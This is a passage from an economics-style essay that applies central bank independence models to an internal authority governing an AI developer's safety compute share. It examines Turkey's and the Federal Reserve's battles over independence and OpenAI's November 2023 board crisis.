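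Independence and conservatism stop being substitutes when the delegate's aims are uncertain enough. *Central Bank Independence and Conservatism under Uncertainty* (Hefeker and Zimmer, 2011) models a government that knows how much the central bank cares about inflation but not exactly what level of output it is aiming for. A more independent bank is freer to pursue that unknown target. If the uncertainty is large, a more independent bank therefore needs a more conservative banker, who will concentrate on inflation, the goal that everyone understands.

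That remedy may not work for compute, where people understand safety less well than capabilities. Extra weight on safety protects against temptation but makes mistakes about safety more harmful. If a delegate misjudges S by 10 points, the safety share moves by 5 points at a weight of 1, by 6.7 points at a weight of 2, and by the full 10 if she cares only about safety.

### Letting management overrule the authority

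Lohmann's design, in which the government can overrule the banker but takes a loss if it does, works well here. Suppose the authority cares only about safety and wants safety to get 60% of compute. Management can set the share itself, but it then takes a loss of L. Once management knows the surprise e, it would gain 2·(s − 30 − e/2)² by replacing the authority's share s with its own choice. The authority can calculate this gain too, so it picks the highest share that management will leave in place.

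If L is 200 and the surprise is below 40 points, the highest tolerable share is 40 + e/2, the same as in the original plan. The authority that did worst when nobody could overrule it now does as well as an ideal rule, and management never has to overrule it.

This depends on setting the penalty L correctly. If L is 50, the share averages 35%, and if L is 800, it averages 50%. The right penalty is b²/2, so if the temptation b doubles to 40 points, the penalty has to rise from 200 to 800. If it stays at 200, the share averages only 30%, which is less than the 33% that a delegate with weight 2 would choose if nobody could overrule her.

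A developer would have to set the penalty years ahead, without knowing how strong the temptation to overrule the authority will be. A fine in dollars could be trivial by the time that temptation arises. A compulsory delay adjusts better. If management had to wait a month before overruling the authority, with the authority's share still in force, it would lose more by waiting as capabilities work became more valuable. The developer would still have to guess how long the delay should be, but that guess would not go out of date as quickly as the size of a fine.

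### Telling safety work from capabilities work

Statistical offices publish inflation every month, so anyone can compare it with the central bank's target. Nobody can publish a comparable number for how safe an AI system is. The authority has to rely on the share of compute used for safety research, which measures effort rather than results, and management can raise the reported share by calling more of the company's work safety research.

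The records that could expose this are limited. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's estimate of about 6% for safety relies on best-effort labels. The company also says in its registration statement, a filing for investors, that it plans and assesses compute as a whole rather than by individual workload.

The illustration can show how much auditing the authority needs. Suppose it orders a share R and management delivers a true share s, passing off the rest as safety work. Audits make this costly, so management bears an extra loss of k·(R − s)². Without a surprise, it delivers

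s = (60 + k·R)/(2 + k)

If k = 2, an order to spend 40% of research compute on safety produces 35%. The authority can correct for imperfect audits by ordering 50%, which produces 40%. If k = 0.5, it has to order 80% to get 40%. If the audits are so poor that k is below one third, even an order for 100% produces less than 40%.

Some work serves both purposes. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and an auditor could not call it dishonest to label that work safety research. Gan modeled a regulator that commits to a fixed division of compute before it knows how safety research works, and calculated how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known. The risks in this scenario are assumed rather than measured. In the cases where safety work does not advance capabilities, the difference is at most 0.28 percentage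 points. When safety work might advance capabilities, the difference reaches 5.9 points in the main case, because safety work that does so slows progress less, and a regulator that knew this would have ordered more of it.

Learning in advance whether safety work advances capabilities removes all 5.9 points, while learning in advance whether safety research is unproductive removes none. An auditor with limited time should therefore find out which safety projects also speed up capabilities before grading their quality. The authority could also require separate accounts for pure safety work, mixed work and pure capabilities work, and forbid management from changing the definitions midway. This would make a fall in safety's share much harder to hide, though its level would still be debatable.

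### How rivals respond

When one developer binds itself, its rivals may speed up. Economists study this problem as strategic delegation. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, analyzed owners who set their managers' goals knowing that competitors will react.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If one owner tells her manager to value sales for their own sake, he can credibly make 6 units. The rival cuts back to 3, so her firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. But if both owners do this, each firm makes 4.8 units and earns only about 11.5.

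A safety-weighted authority resembles a manager with the opposite instructions, to hold output back. If one firm cuts its output from 4 units to 2, its rival expands from 4 to 5, which offsets half of the cut. The restrained firm earns 10 and its rival earns 25. The result differs when firms compete on price, because a firm that raises its price makes it attractive for its rival to do the same. We therefore cannot determine from theory alone whether AI developers would speed up or slow down when a competitor holds back.

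*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) studies this question for three developers that race for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each chooses what share of its compute to use for capabilities research. In the main scenario, each uses 50%, and the probability of a catastrophe is 75%. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, and is a judgment rather than an estimate from data.

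If one developer cuts its capabilities research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs as well, from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three had to make the same cut, the risk would fall to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. But when one of three developers makes only a small cut in this model, the others speed up if the prize for winning is less than three times what each developer keeps without it.

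A rival's response may also depend on who is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a pattern in which two profit-maximizing firms compete and the one behind always races. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. A leader that binds itself here does not speed up its rival, because the rival is already racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave similarly, since participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A company would probably find an authority easiest to accept when it is clearly ahead and hardest when it is struggling to catch up.

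Warning rivals about the danger may not slow them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race in which a catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it. The size of the harm therefore doesn't affect each player's choice between moving first and letting the other do so.

A rule that binds every developer at once can leave all of them better off. The formula in Gan's race model gives each developer an expected payoff more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, mainly because the developer is far more likely to survive to receive it. Each would still gain by secretly speeding up, so they would not keep a voluntary agreement to go slower.

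*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves a related result for two companies that work on the same product. One builds a general AI model, the other adapts it, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. In one example, the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns about 0.19. If a regulator requires the first company to reach 0.5 and the second to bring the product to 1, each earns 0.25. Both companies would have liked to promise these levels without a regulator, but the second would have cut its effort once the first had done its part.

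A weak requirement on only one of the companies can reduce safety. If a requirement of 0.49 applies only to the second company, the first stops investing in safety and leaves the work to its partner. Safety drops to 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. These companies are partners rather than competitors, so the result does not directly apply to a race. But an authority could cause a similar problem inside a developer if its requirement applied only to the safety team and other teams then stopped doing their own safety work.

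In Gan's race model, requiring every developer to raise safety from 5% to 25% of all compute lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. The developers respond by taking compute away from customers and raising capabilities research from 50% to 75%. Developers could get around an authority's rule in the same way if the authority controlled the safety share but not the total amount of research compute.

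Developers might also bind themselves only if others do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which ignoring safety makes a team faster but may cause a disaster in which it loses everything. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, each team's interest conflicts with the common interest when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, teams choose safety anyway. Below it, everyone gains from taking the risk, so punishing unsafe teams does harm.

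Han and colleagues instead let pairs of teams agree to act safely, and punish only those that break the agreement. In the range where interests conflict, this produced more safety than punishment alone, without stifling teams that took small risks openly. A developer could copy this by giving its authority a charter that requires 40% of research compute to go to safety if the main competitors accept the same rule, and a lower share if they do not. But "our competitors are not doing it" is an easy excuse for breaking a promise, so the authority, rather than management, would have to judge whether competitors have accepted the rule.

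### Safety work that needs capable models

A developer could commit a large share of its compute to safety too early. Methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones, and the most productive safety researchers may be AI systems that do not exist yet. On this view, a developer that wants safety should first build more capable models.

The illustration allows for this by setting S at 60% rather than 100%, and S can change during crunch time. If the best share for safety is only 40% at the start, the original plan calls for 30% then. An authority bound to a number fixed years earlier would set the wrong share, so its charter should give it a goal and let it revise the share.

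How much the objection matters depends on how quickly safety research becomes more productive as models improve. In Gan's work on compute allocation, early safety research is valuable because the knowledge protects against every later danger. Developers should therefore devote more compute to it early on, relative to what they give customers, unless its productivity rises fast. In the race model, by contrast, if developers learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only make them spend longer with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

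Management can always say that safety research has to wait for the next model, and sometimes it will be right. Someone with no stake in releasing the model should judge the claim.

### A crunch time that comes only once

Central banks can build a reputation because they make the same kind of decision many times, but crunch time may happen only once, and quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan reports median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period, but the forecasts' 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

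Much of the risk could fall within an even shorter period. In Gan's main scenario, AI covers the first half of the distance in about 15 of the 18 months and the second half in only 3. Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk lies in the second half. A company that reviews its compute budgets every quarter, as OpenAI did in the Superalignment case, might review them only once during those 3 months.

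Reputation does little to restrain management in these conditions. In Barro and Gordon's 1983 model, the full bias returns if the policymaker gives no weight to the future. Delegation therefore matters more, because an authority that management cannot easily remove does not depend on management's wish to be trusted later. A charter that takes two years to change would be enough, since it would outlast an 18-month crunch time.

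But a new authority would have no time to learn, and nobody would know how it behaves under pressure. The developer could deal with both problems by letting the authority set the safety share for ordinary research years earlier, when mistakes do less harm. Its members would learn which figures to trust, and outsiders could see how much weight they really give to safety. The developer would also have to check that the authority's procedures are fast enough. If a body meets four times a year and needs a month to study each request, most of those last three months could pass before it decides anything.

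## How central banks keep and lose independence

A government that can appoint a conservative central banker can usually remove her. McCallum (1995) therefore argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that delegating monetary policy only relocates the temptation to break a promise of low inflation. Once firms and workers have fixed their wages, a government that would have created surprise inflation itself has the same reason to replace a banker who refuses to.

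McCallum argued that high inflation is not inevitable, because a central bank that understands the problem can choose not to create surprise inflation and can still respond to recessions. His *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010) defended independence on the ground that it makes policymakers more patient. Lower interest rates raise output and employment within two or three months, but the extra inflation arrives only after a year or two, so an impatient policymaker leans toward lower rates. An independent bank can take the longer view only while the government leaves it alone, so McCallum's 1995 objection still needs an answer.

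### The cost of taking the power back

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, formalized the objection that delegation does nothing for a government's credibility if the government can take the power back whenever it likes without penalty. Jensen then added a penalty for replacing the banker, which grows with the square of the change.

A simplified version, using the notation of the Barro-Gordon model, shows what such a cost does. Suppose the government has told its banker to deliver zero inflation but can push her to a rate of p at a cost of c·p². Leaving out shocks, it minimizes

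x·p² + (p − pᵉ − k)² + c·p²

Firms and workers foresee this, so inflation settles at

p = k/(x + c)

With x = k = 1, inflation is 1 when there is no penalty for interference (c = 0), 0.5 when c is 1, and 0.1 when c is 9. It never reaches zero, because the penalty for a very small amount of interference is almost zero.

A fixed cost works better in this example. If people expect zero inflation, the government gains at most 0.5 from surprise inflation, so any fixed cost above 0.5 keeps it from interfering at all. A government that wants to bind itself should therefore make even minor interference difficult, for instance by requiring a public vote before it can instruct the bank.

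Jensen also found that making a central banker harder to replace can backfire. It improves bad outcomes but makes the best policy less credible. A government protecting its reputation keeps its word because it fears what would happen if it broke it, and it has less to fear when the banker is harder to replace.

Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied to McCallum that political institutions can make it slow, unrewarding or impossible for a government to take power back from a central bank. The government may need majorities in two chambers, or the consent of a coalition partner who likes the bank as it is. Rogoff pointed out that even a delay can be enough. The government may also lose credibility with lenders, who demand higher interest rates when they expect higher inflation.

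The obstacles to changing a central bank's legal status vary a great deal between countries. New Zealand's parliament has a single chamber and can change the central bank's law by a simple majority. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that can be amended only if all member states agree. McCallum is right that delegation alone binds nobody, but it can help where politicians find it harder to change the bank than to change interest rates.

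### Independence and inflation across countries

In a 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence from 1 to 4 by averaging two earlier indices, which were based on factors such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank has to finance the government. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had average inflation of about 3%. The United States scored 3.5 and averaged 4.1%. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6%, while Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5%.

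Alesina and Summers found no relationship between independence and economic growth, unemployment, or how much growth varied from year to year. The last result is surprising, because in Rogoff's model a conservative central banker lowers inflation but makes output vary more. One possible explanation is that an independent bank avoids the swings politicians cause when they stimulate the economy before elections.

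A comparison of 16 countries cannot show that independence caused the low inflation, because a public that hates inflation may demand both an independent bank and stable prices. Germans, for example, remembered the hyperinflation of 1923.

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied central bank charters in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They coded 16 features of each charter, including the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal, the bank's objectives and the limits on its lending to the government. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries, but it barely predicted inflation in developing ones.

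The study also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor, and this did predict inflation in developing countries. The rate ranged from 0.03 changes a year in Iceland, or one every 33 years, to 0.93 in Argentina, where governors lasted about 13 months on average. The study suggested that a rate above 0.2 to 0.25 a year is a warning sign, because governors are then replaced more often than governments usually are. Where politicians ignore the charter, a governor's actual tenure is better evidence of independence than the term written in the law.

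But turnover is an imperfect measure too. A governor who does whatever the president wants may stay for decades, and a government may fire a governor because inflation is already high. Turnover also predicted little among rich countries, where few governors lost their jobs early.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues (2008) found that inflation fell most after central bank reforms in countries whose political systems placed moderate limits on politicians. Politicians could ignore the new law where those limits were weak, and reform had little to improve where they were strong because policy was already reasonably good.

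Legal indices of central bank independence fit Japan poorly. Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* summarizes a study by the economist Thomas Cargill, who points out that the Bank of Japan kept prices stable before 1998 even though the law gave it very little independence. In practice, the bank had far more freedom than its charter suggested. Cargill thinks the US Federal Reserve has less freedom than its charter suggests, and he would rather see reformers work on transparency and accountability than on legal independence. His criticism of the indices is persuasive, but it does not show that independence is useless.

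Carola Binder measured political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 by reading analysts' country reports and recording when they described politicians as pressuring the bank. Halac and Yared (2020) report in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* that she found an average of 10% of central banks faced such pressure, and that it was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Politicians nearly always wanted lower interest rates, and they also pressured banks with strong legal protection. Her count probably misses a good deal of pressure, since analysts can't report private conversations they never hear about.

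### Who defends the bank

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, offered a different explanation for the link between independence and inflation. He argued that a central bank stays independent only while some politically influential group is willing to defend it, and that the most likely group is the financial sector, because inflation erodes the value of the loans banks have made.

Posen built an index of how strongly a country's financial sector would oppose inflation and how easily it could make itself heard. It used factors such as whether banks could combine lending with other financial business, whether the central bank also regulated them, whether the country was federal, and how many parties shared power. Countries that scored high had more independent central banks and lower inflation. Once he controlled for the index, legal independence did not help explain differences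 in inflation.

The index describes institutions rather than what bankers said or did, so it is indirect evidence. Still, events in Germany in 1997 support the broader idea that a central bank needs allies. The finance minister, Theo Waigel, wanted to revalue the Bundesbank's gold and use the paper profit to improve the government's budget. The bank objected publicly, the press and much of the public took its side, and within days the government agreed not to take the money that year.

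Support from financiers alone may not be enough to keep a central bank independent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recounts the end of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had chartered in 1816. Private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, and the president could appoint and remove only the other five. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the charter, attacking the bank as a servant of the rich, and voters reelected him easily. Congress did not create another central bank until 1913, after a series of financial panics.

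### Turkey from 2019

Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, after a banking crisis, and made price stability its primary goal. In July 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to appoint the governor on his own. Erdoğan maintains that high interest rates cause inflation, but most economists believe they reduce it. In the table, the figures for the last governor run to the end of 2025.

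| Governor | In office | Policy interest rate, start to end | Annual inflation, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 to July 2019 | 7.5% to 24% | 7% to 16% |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 to November 2020 | 24% to 10.25% | 16% to 12% |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 to March 2021 | 10.25% to 19% | 12% to 16% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 to June 2023 | 19% to 8.5% | 16% to 40%, with a peak of 85.5% |
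| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 to February 2024 | 8.5% to 45% | 40% to 65% |
| Fatih Karahan | From February 2024 | 45% to 38% | 65% to 31% |

President Erdoğan dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, the governor of Turkey's central bank, in July 2019, before the end of his term, and said openly that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions to cut rates. His successor, Murat Uysal, cut them nine times in ten months. Erdoğan dismissed Uysal in November 2020, after the lira had lost about 30% of its value against the dollar that year.

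Naci Ağbal, the governor of Turkey's central bank, spent his four months in office trying to restore confidence. On March 18, 2021, he raised the policy rate by two percentage points to 19%, and two days later President Erdoğan fired him. The lira fell sharply when markets reopened.

Kavcıoğlu, who had criticized high interest rates in a newspaper column, kept the rate at 19% for six months, then began to cut it in September 2021. In October, Erdoğan removed three members of the bank's rate-setting committee, and a week later the committee cut the rate by another two points. By December the rate had fallen to 14%, and inflation had risen from 19% to 36%. Inflation peaked at 85.5% in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere that year, but euro area inflation peaked at 10.6% in the same month.

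Turkey had a public inflation target of 5% throughout, so anyone could see how badly the central bank was missing it. But the person with the power to respond was President Erdoğan, who was asking for lower rates. In January 2022 he also replaced the head of the national statistics office, a few weeks after it had published the 36% inflation figure.

After winning reelection in May 2023, Erdoğan changed course and appointed a finance minister and a central bank governor who favored higher interest rates. The bank had raised its rate to 50% by March 2024, but inflation climbed to 75% that May. At the end of 2025, more than two years after the change in policy, inflation was still 31%, about twice what it had been when Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya.

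Turkey changed its central bank governor five times between July 2019 and February 2024. That is more than once a year, and over four times the rate that Cukierman and his coauthors treated as a warning sign. An index based on the central bank's charter would have captured the new appointment power in 2018 but little of what followed.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Congress gave the Federal Reserve, or Fed, several protections. The seven governors on its board serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause". The Fed also funds itself instead of depending on Congress for its budget. The seven governors and five of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Bank presidents vote on interest rates.

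President Donald Trump pressed the Fed for lower rates from the start of his second term in January 2025. That April he wrote that Fed chair Jerome Powell's departure could not come fast enough. Stocks and the dollar fell, and within days Trump said he had no intention of firing him. Investors had given the Fed the kind of support that Posen describes, but the attacks soon resumed. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of him. It formally concerned his testimony to Congress about building renovations, but Powell called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates.

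In August 2025 Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had accused Cook of making false statements on mortgage applications she filed before joining the board. Cook denied it and sued. A district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued, and an appeals court let the order stand.

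On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court left it in place by five votes to four. The Court rejected the government's arguments that courts could not review the president's reasons and that almost any reason would do. It said that cause must meet a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that governors who knew they could be removed for any past misstep would have that in mind when they voted.

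The decision rested on the narrower point that Trump had not given Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The justices did not decide whether she had done anything wrong, and they said she was not entitled to a full trial.

The Court also ruled that day, six to three, that Trump could fire two members of the Federal Trade Commission (ABA Banking Journal, *Supreme Court rejects effort to fire Fed’s Cook*, 2026). Roberts justified treating the Fed differently on the grounds that it descends from the early national banks, which were also free of presidential control. The Fed therefore owes its protection largely to its history, and an agency without that history could not count on the same result, even if the economic case for its independence were equally good.

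To supply the missing procedure, Trump set up a committee in October to investigate Cook and ordered a closed, four-hour hearing at the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) lists the committee's three members, all officials in Trump's administration, and gives the postponed hearing's new date as December 14. Cook's lawyers at first welcomed a chance to clear her name. But in November one of them said she had no legal obligation to appear, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

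In early December 2026, more than 15 months after Trump tried to fire her, Cook was still a governor. A required hearing may not be impartial, and the courts may still have to decide whether the president has shown cause. But the delay has mattered, because Cook has continued to vote on interest rates.

Trump has had more success with appointments, though so far they have not brought him lower rates. He chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell as chair in May 2026 and told an audience that rates would fall "very quickly" (NDTV Profit, *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call*, 2026). Instead, the Fed left rates unchanged in June and raised them in September to 3.75%–4%, the first increase in three years. Inflation was well above the Fed's 2% target, and investors expected another increase at the December 8–9 meeting.

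A new Federal Reserve chair has only one of the twelve votes on the committee that sets interest rates. Powell made it harder for Trump to gain a majority on the board by staying on as an ordinary governor, which he can do until January 2028. WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* reports that this has kept Trump from filling the seat. Trump blamed the committee rather than Warsh for the September interest rate increase, but said Warsh should have voted against it.

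Trump and Warsh's private conversations are harder to assess. Trump said on December 3 that Warsh had called him that morning to praise the economy. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that they have spoken several times since May, and that earlier calls were missing from the Fed's published calendars. Powell had disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and what they discussed. The September increase suggests that Warsh has not given in, but a chair who wants people to believe in his independence has good reason to disclose these contacts.

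### Ways to lose independence

A politician can gain control of a central bank without firing anyone. The table gives an example of each of the main ways to gain control and the arrangements that make it harder.

| Route | Example | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Turkey's president removed three governors between 2019 and 2021 | Fixed terms, narrow grounds for removal and courts that can review them |
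| Appointments | A US Senate bill of 2010 would have let the president choose the head of the New York Fed | Long, staggered terms and more than one appointing body |
| Change of mandate | Argentina widened its central bank's goals in 2012 and let it lend more to the government | A law that is difficult to amend |
| Control of budget | Hungary cut its governor's pay by about 75% in 2010 | Income of the bank's own and pay that is fixed for the whole term |
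| Pressure without legal change | Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chair for easy money before the 1972 election | Published votes and records of contacts with politicians |

Appointments are hard to object to because someone has to make them and an elected government has a good claim to do so. McCallum opposed the 2010 bill because the regional Fed presidents tend to worry more about inflation than the Fed's governors do and are further from Washington politics. If the US president chose both groups, a single election could eventually change the whole committee.

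A change of mandate may be legitimate, since the legislature sets a central bank's goal. Argentina's change made the bank less accountable as well as less independent. The earlier charter required the bank to preserve the value of the currency. The new one added financial stability, employment and economic development with social equity, so the bank could defend almost any decision by citing one of its goals.

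A central bank's loss of independence is hardest to detect when politicians apply pressure without changing the law. Thomas Drechsel used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. To separate pressure from ordinary conversation, he used Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns. He found that pressure for easier money raised prices strongly and persistently but did not raise output.

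Halac and Yared model a central bank under political pressure that outsiders cannot observe. Without constraints, the bank chooses inflation in proportion to that pressure. The best arrangement that can hold without outside enforcement is a cap on inflation. If the bank exceeds the cap, people expect high inflation in the next period, and this prospect deters the bank from exceeding it when pressure is moderate. If very strong pressure is rare, however, the best cap is tight enough that the bank will sometimes break it. Brief pressure can then raise inflation even after the pressure ends, because people continue to expect high inflation.

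### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in his book *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should give power to people whom voters cannot remove. The economic case for an independent central bank assumes a government that means well but cannot keep its promises. Tucker adds an older political worry that any institution with great power may abuse it.

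He thinks elected legislators should delegate to an independent agency only if five conditions hold. They can state a goal clearly enough for outsiders to check whether the agency is meeting it. The public's wishes about that goal are fairly settled. Politicians have real trouble committing themselves to it. Legislators have good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. The agency would not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses.

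Tucker puts most weight on the clear goal. People can hold an agency to a target of 2% inflation, but an agency told to act prudently in the public interest can claim success whatever it does. Legislators also have to understand the goal well enough to question the agency about it. Most could explain to a voter why low inflation is desirable, but few could explain a formula for setting interest rates.

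The Fed only partly meets this standard. Congress told it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but the Fed chose the 2% inflation target in 2012. McCallum would have Congress pick a price index and instruct the Fed to keep inflation close to zero. The Fed would then choose how to do it, and members of Congress could not complain that they had never agreed to the goal.

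Tucker argues that officials will pursue a clear goal even when a president wants something else, because they care about the respect of the public and their peers and will lose it if they fail at a task that everyone can observe. Fischer (1995), in *The Unending Search for Monetary Salvation*, likewise observed that central bankers mix with one another and reinforce each other's conservative views. The desire for respect is a weaker incentive for an official who hopes for another job from the president, and Turkey's experience suggests that respect does little to protect a governor whom the president can dismiss overnight.

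Tucker also wants legislators and central bankers to agree in advance on what the bank may do in an emergency. In 2008 central banks had to decide within days which failing firms to lend to, and their choices helped some owners and creditors much more than others. He thinks a central bank should never stretch its powers in a crisis, even for a good purpose, and should lend only to firms it believes are solvent.

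## Mission boards that acted and were overruled

A mission board is a group of directors or trustees with the power to put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors. Like a conservative central banker, its members are supposed to care more about a long-run goal than the people who supply the money do. Two such boards have openly defied their investors on a major question, one at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and the other at OpenAI in 2023. The Ben & Jerry's decision lasted eleven months before the company's owner defeated it, and the OpenAI decision lasted five days.

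### What OpenAI's board could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the directors elected their own successors, and investors had no say in the choice. The directors appear to have had no duty except to the nonprofit's mission, which was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental task) for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI capped investors' profits and advised them in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary, but it had no seat on the board.

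The directors could have used these powers to set the share of OpenAI's compute that went to safety. No public record shows that they tried, even after the company promised compute to the Superalignment team in July 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members that month. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman the chair, and Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Together, Sutskever and the outsiders could outvote Altman and Brockman.

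At noon on Friday, November 17, the board told Altman on a video call that it was dismissing him as chief executive and director. It wrote in a public statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job, but gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

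Over the weekend, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company collapse. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible reading of OpenAI's legal documents, but it can't have reassured the staff. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and employees who had expected to sell could now lose the chance.

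On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that it stood by its decision. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman, along with colleagues from OpenAI, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Fried and Reiter, relying on press reports, describe heavy private pressure from Microsoft to reinstate Altman. Nadella later denied under oath that he had demanded this. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said Microsoft asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary.

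On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

Sutskever testified that the remaining directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, CTech reports. The proposal did not go ahead.

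On November 22, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, an economist who had coauthored the 1993 study of central bank independence. Microsoft gained an observer on the board. The outgoing directors won some concessions, as Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not regain his own seat until March 2024.

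### Why legal control was not enough

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss anyone at the company, but it could not stop employees from leaving. Much of the company's value lay in what its researchers and engineers knew, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and owned the data centers OpenAI ran on. It also promised to match the pay of anyone who joined it. The staff could therefore have rebuilt much of OpenAI inside Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

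Each employee's choice depended on what the others would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer's shares are worth $2 million if OpenAI carries on and $200,000 if most of her colleagues leave, and that Microsoft's offer is worth $1 million to her. She stays if she expects the others to stay, but if she expects them to leave, she leaves too, as does everyone who reasons the same way. Bank runs work like this, and signatures on a public letter can quickly start a similar rush to leave. Without Microsoft's offer, she would have had far less reason to leave, whatever her colleagues did.

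TIME notes that the staff held valuable equity, but many were also acting out of loyalty to Altman, or anger that nobody would tell them why he had been fired. Even Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, called on the board to step down. Posen thought a central bank needs influential defenders, and OpenAI's board lacked them even among the researchers who shared its concerns.

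The charter made it almost impossible for investors to take power back from the board by legal means. In Lohmann's model, this would count as a huge penalty for overruling the delegate. But investors and staff didn't need to change the charter, because they could threaten to leave the board in control of a company with few employees. The penalty that matters is the one for taking the easiest way around the delegate, and Microsoft had made that penalty small.

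### What former directors said under oath

Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and produced the first sworn public accounts of Altman's dismissal from several of the people involved.

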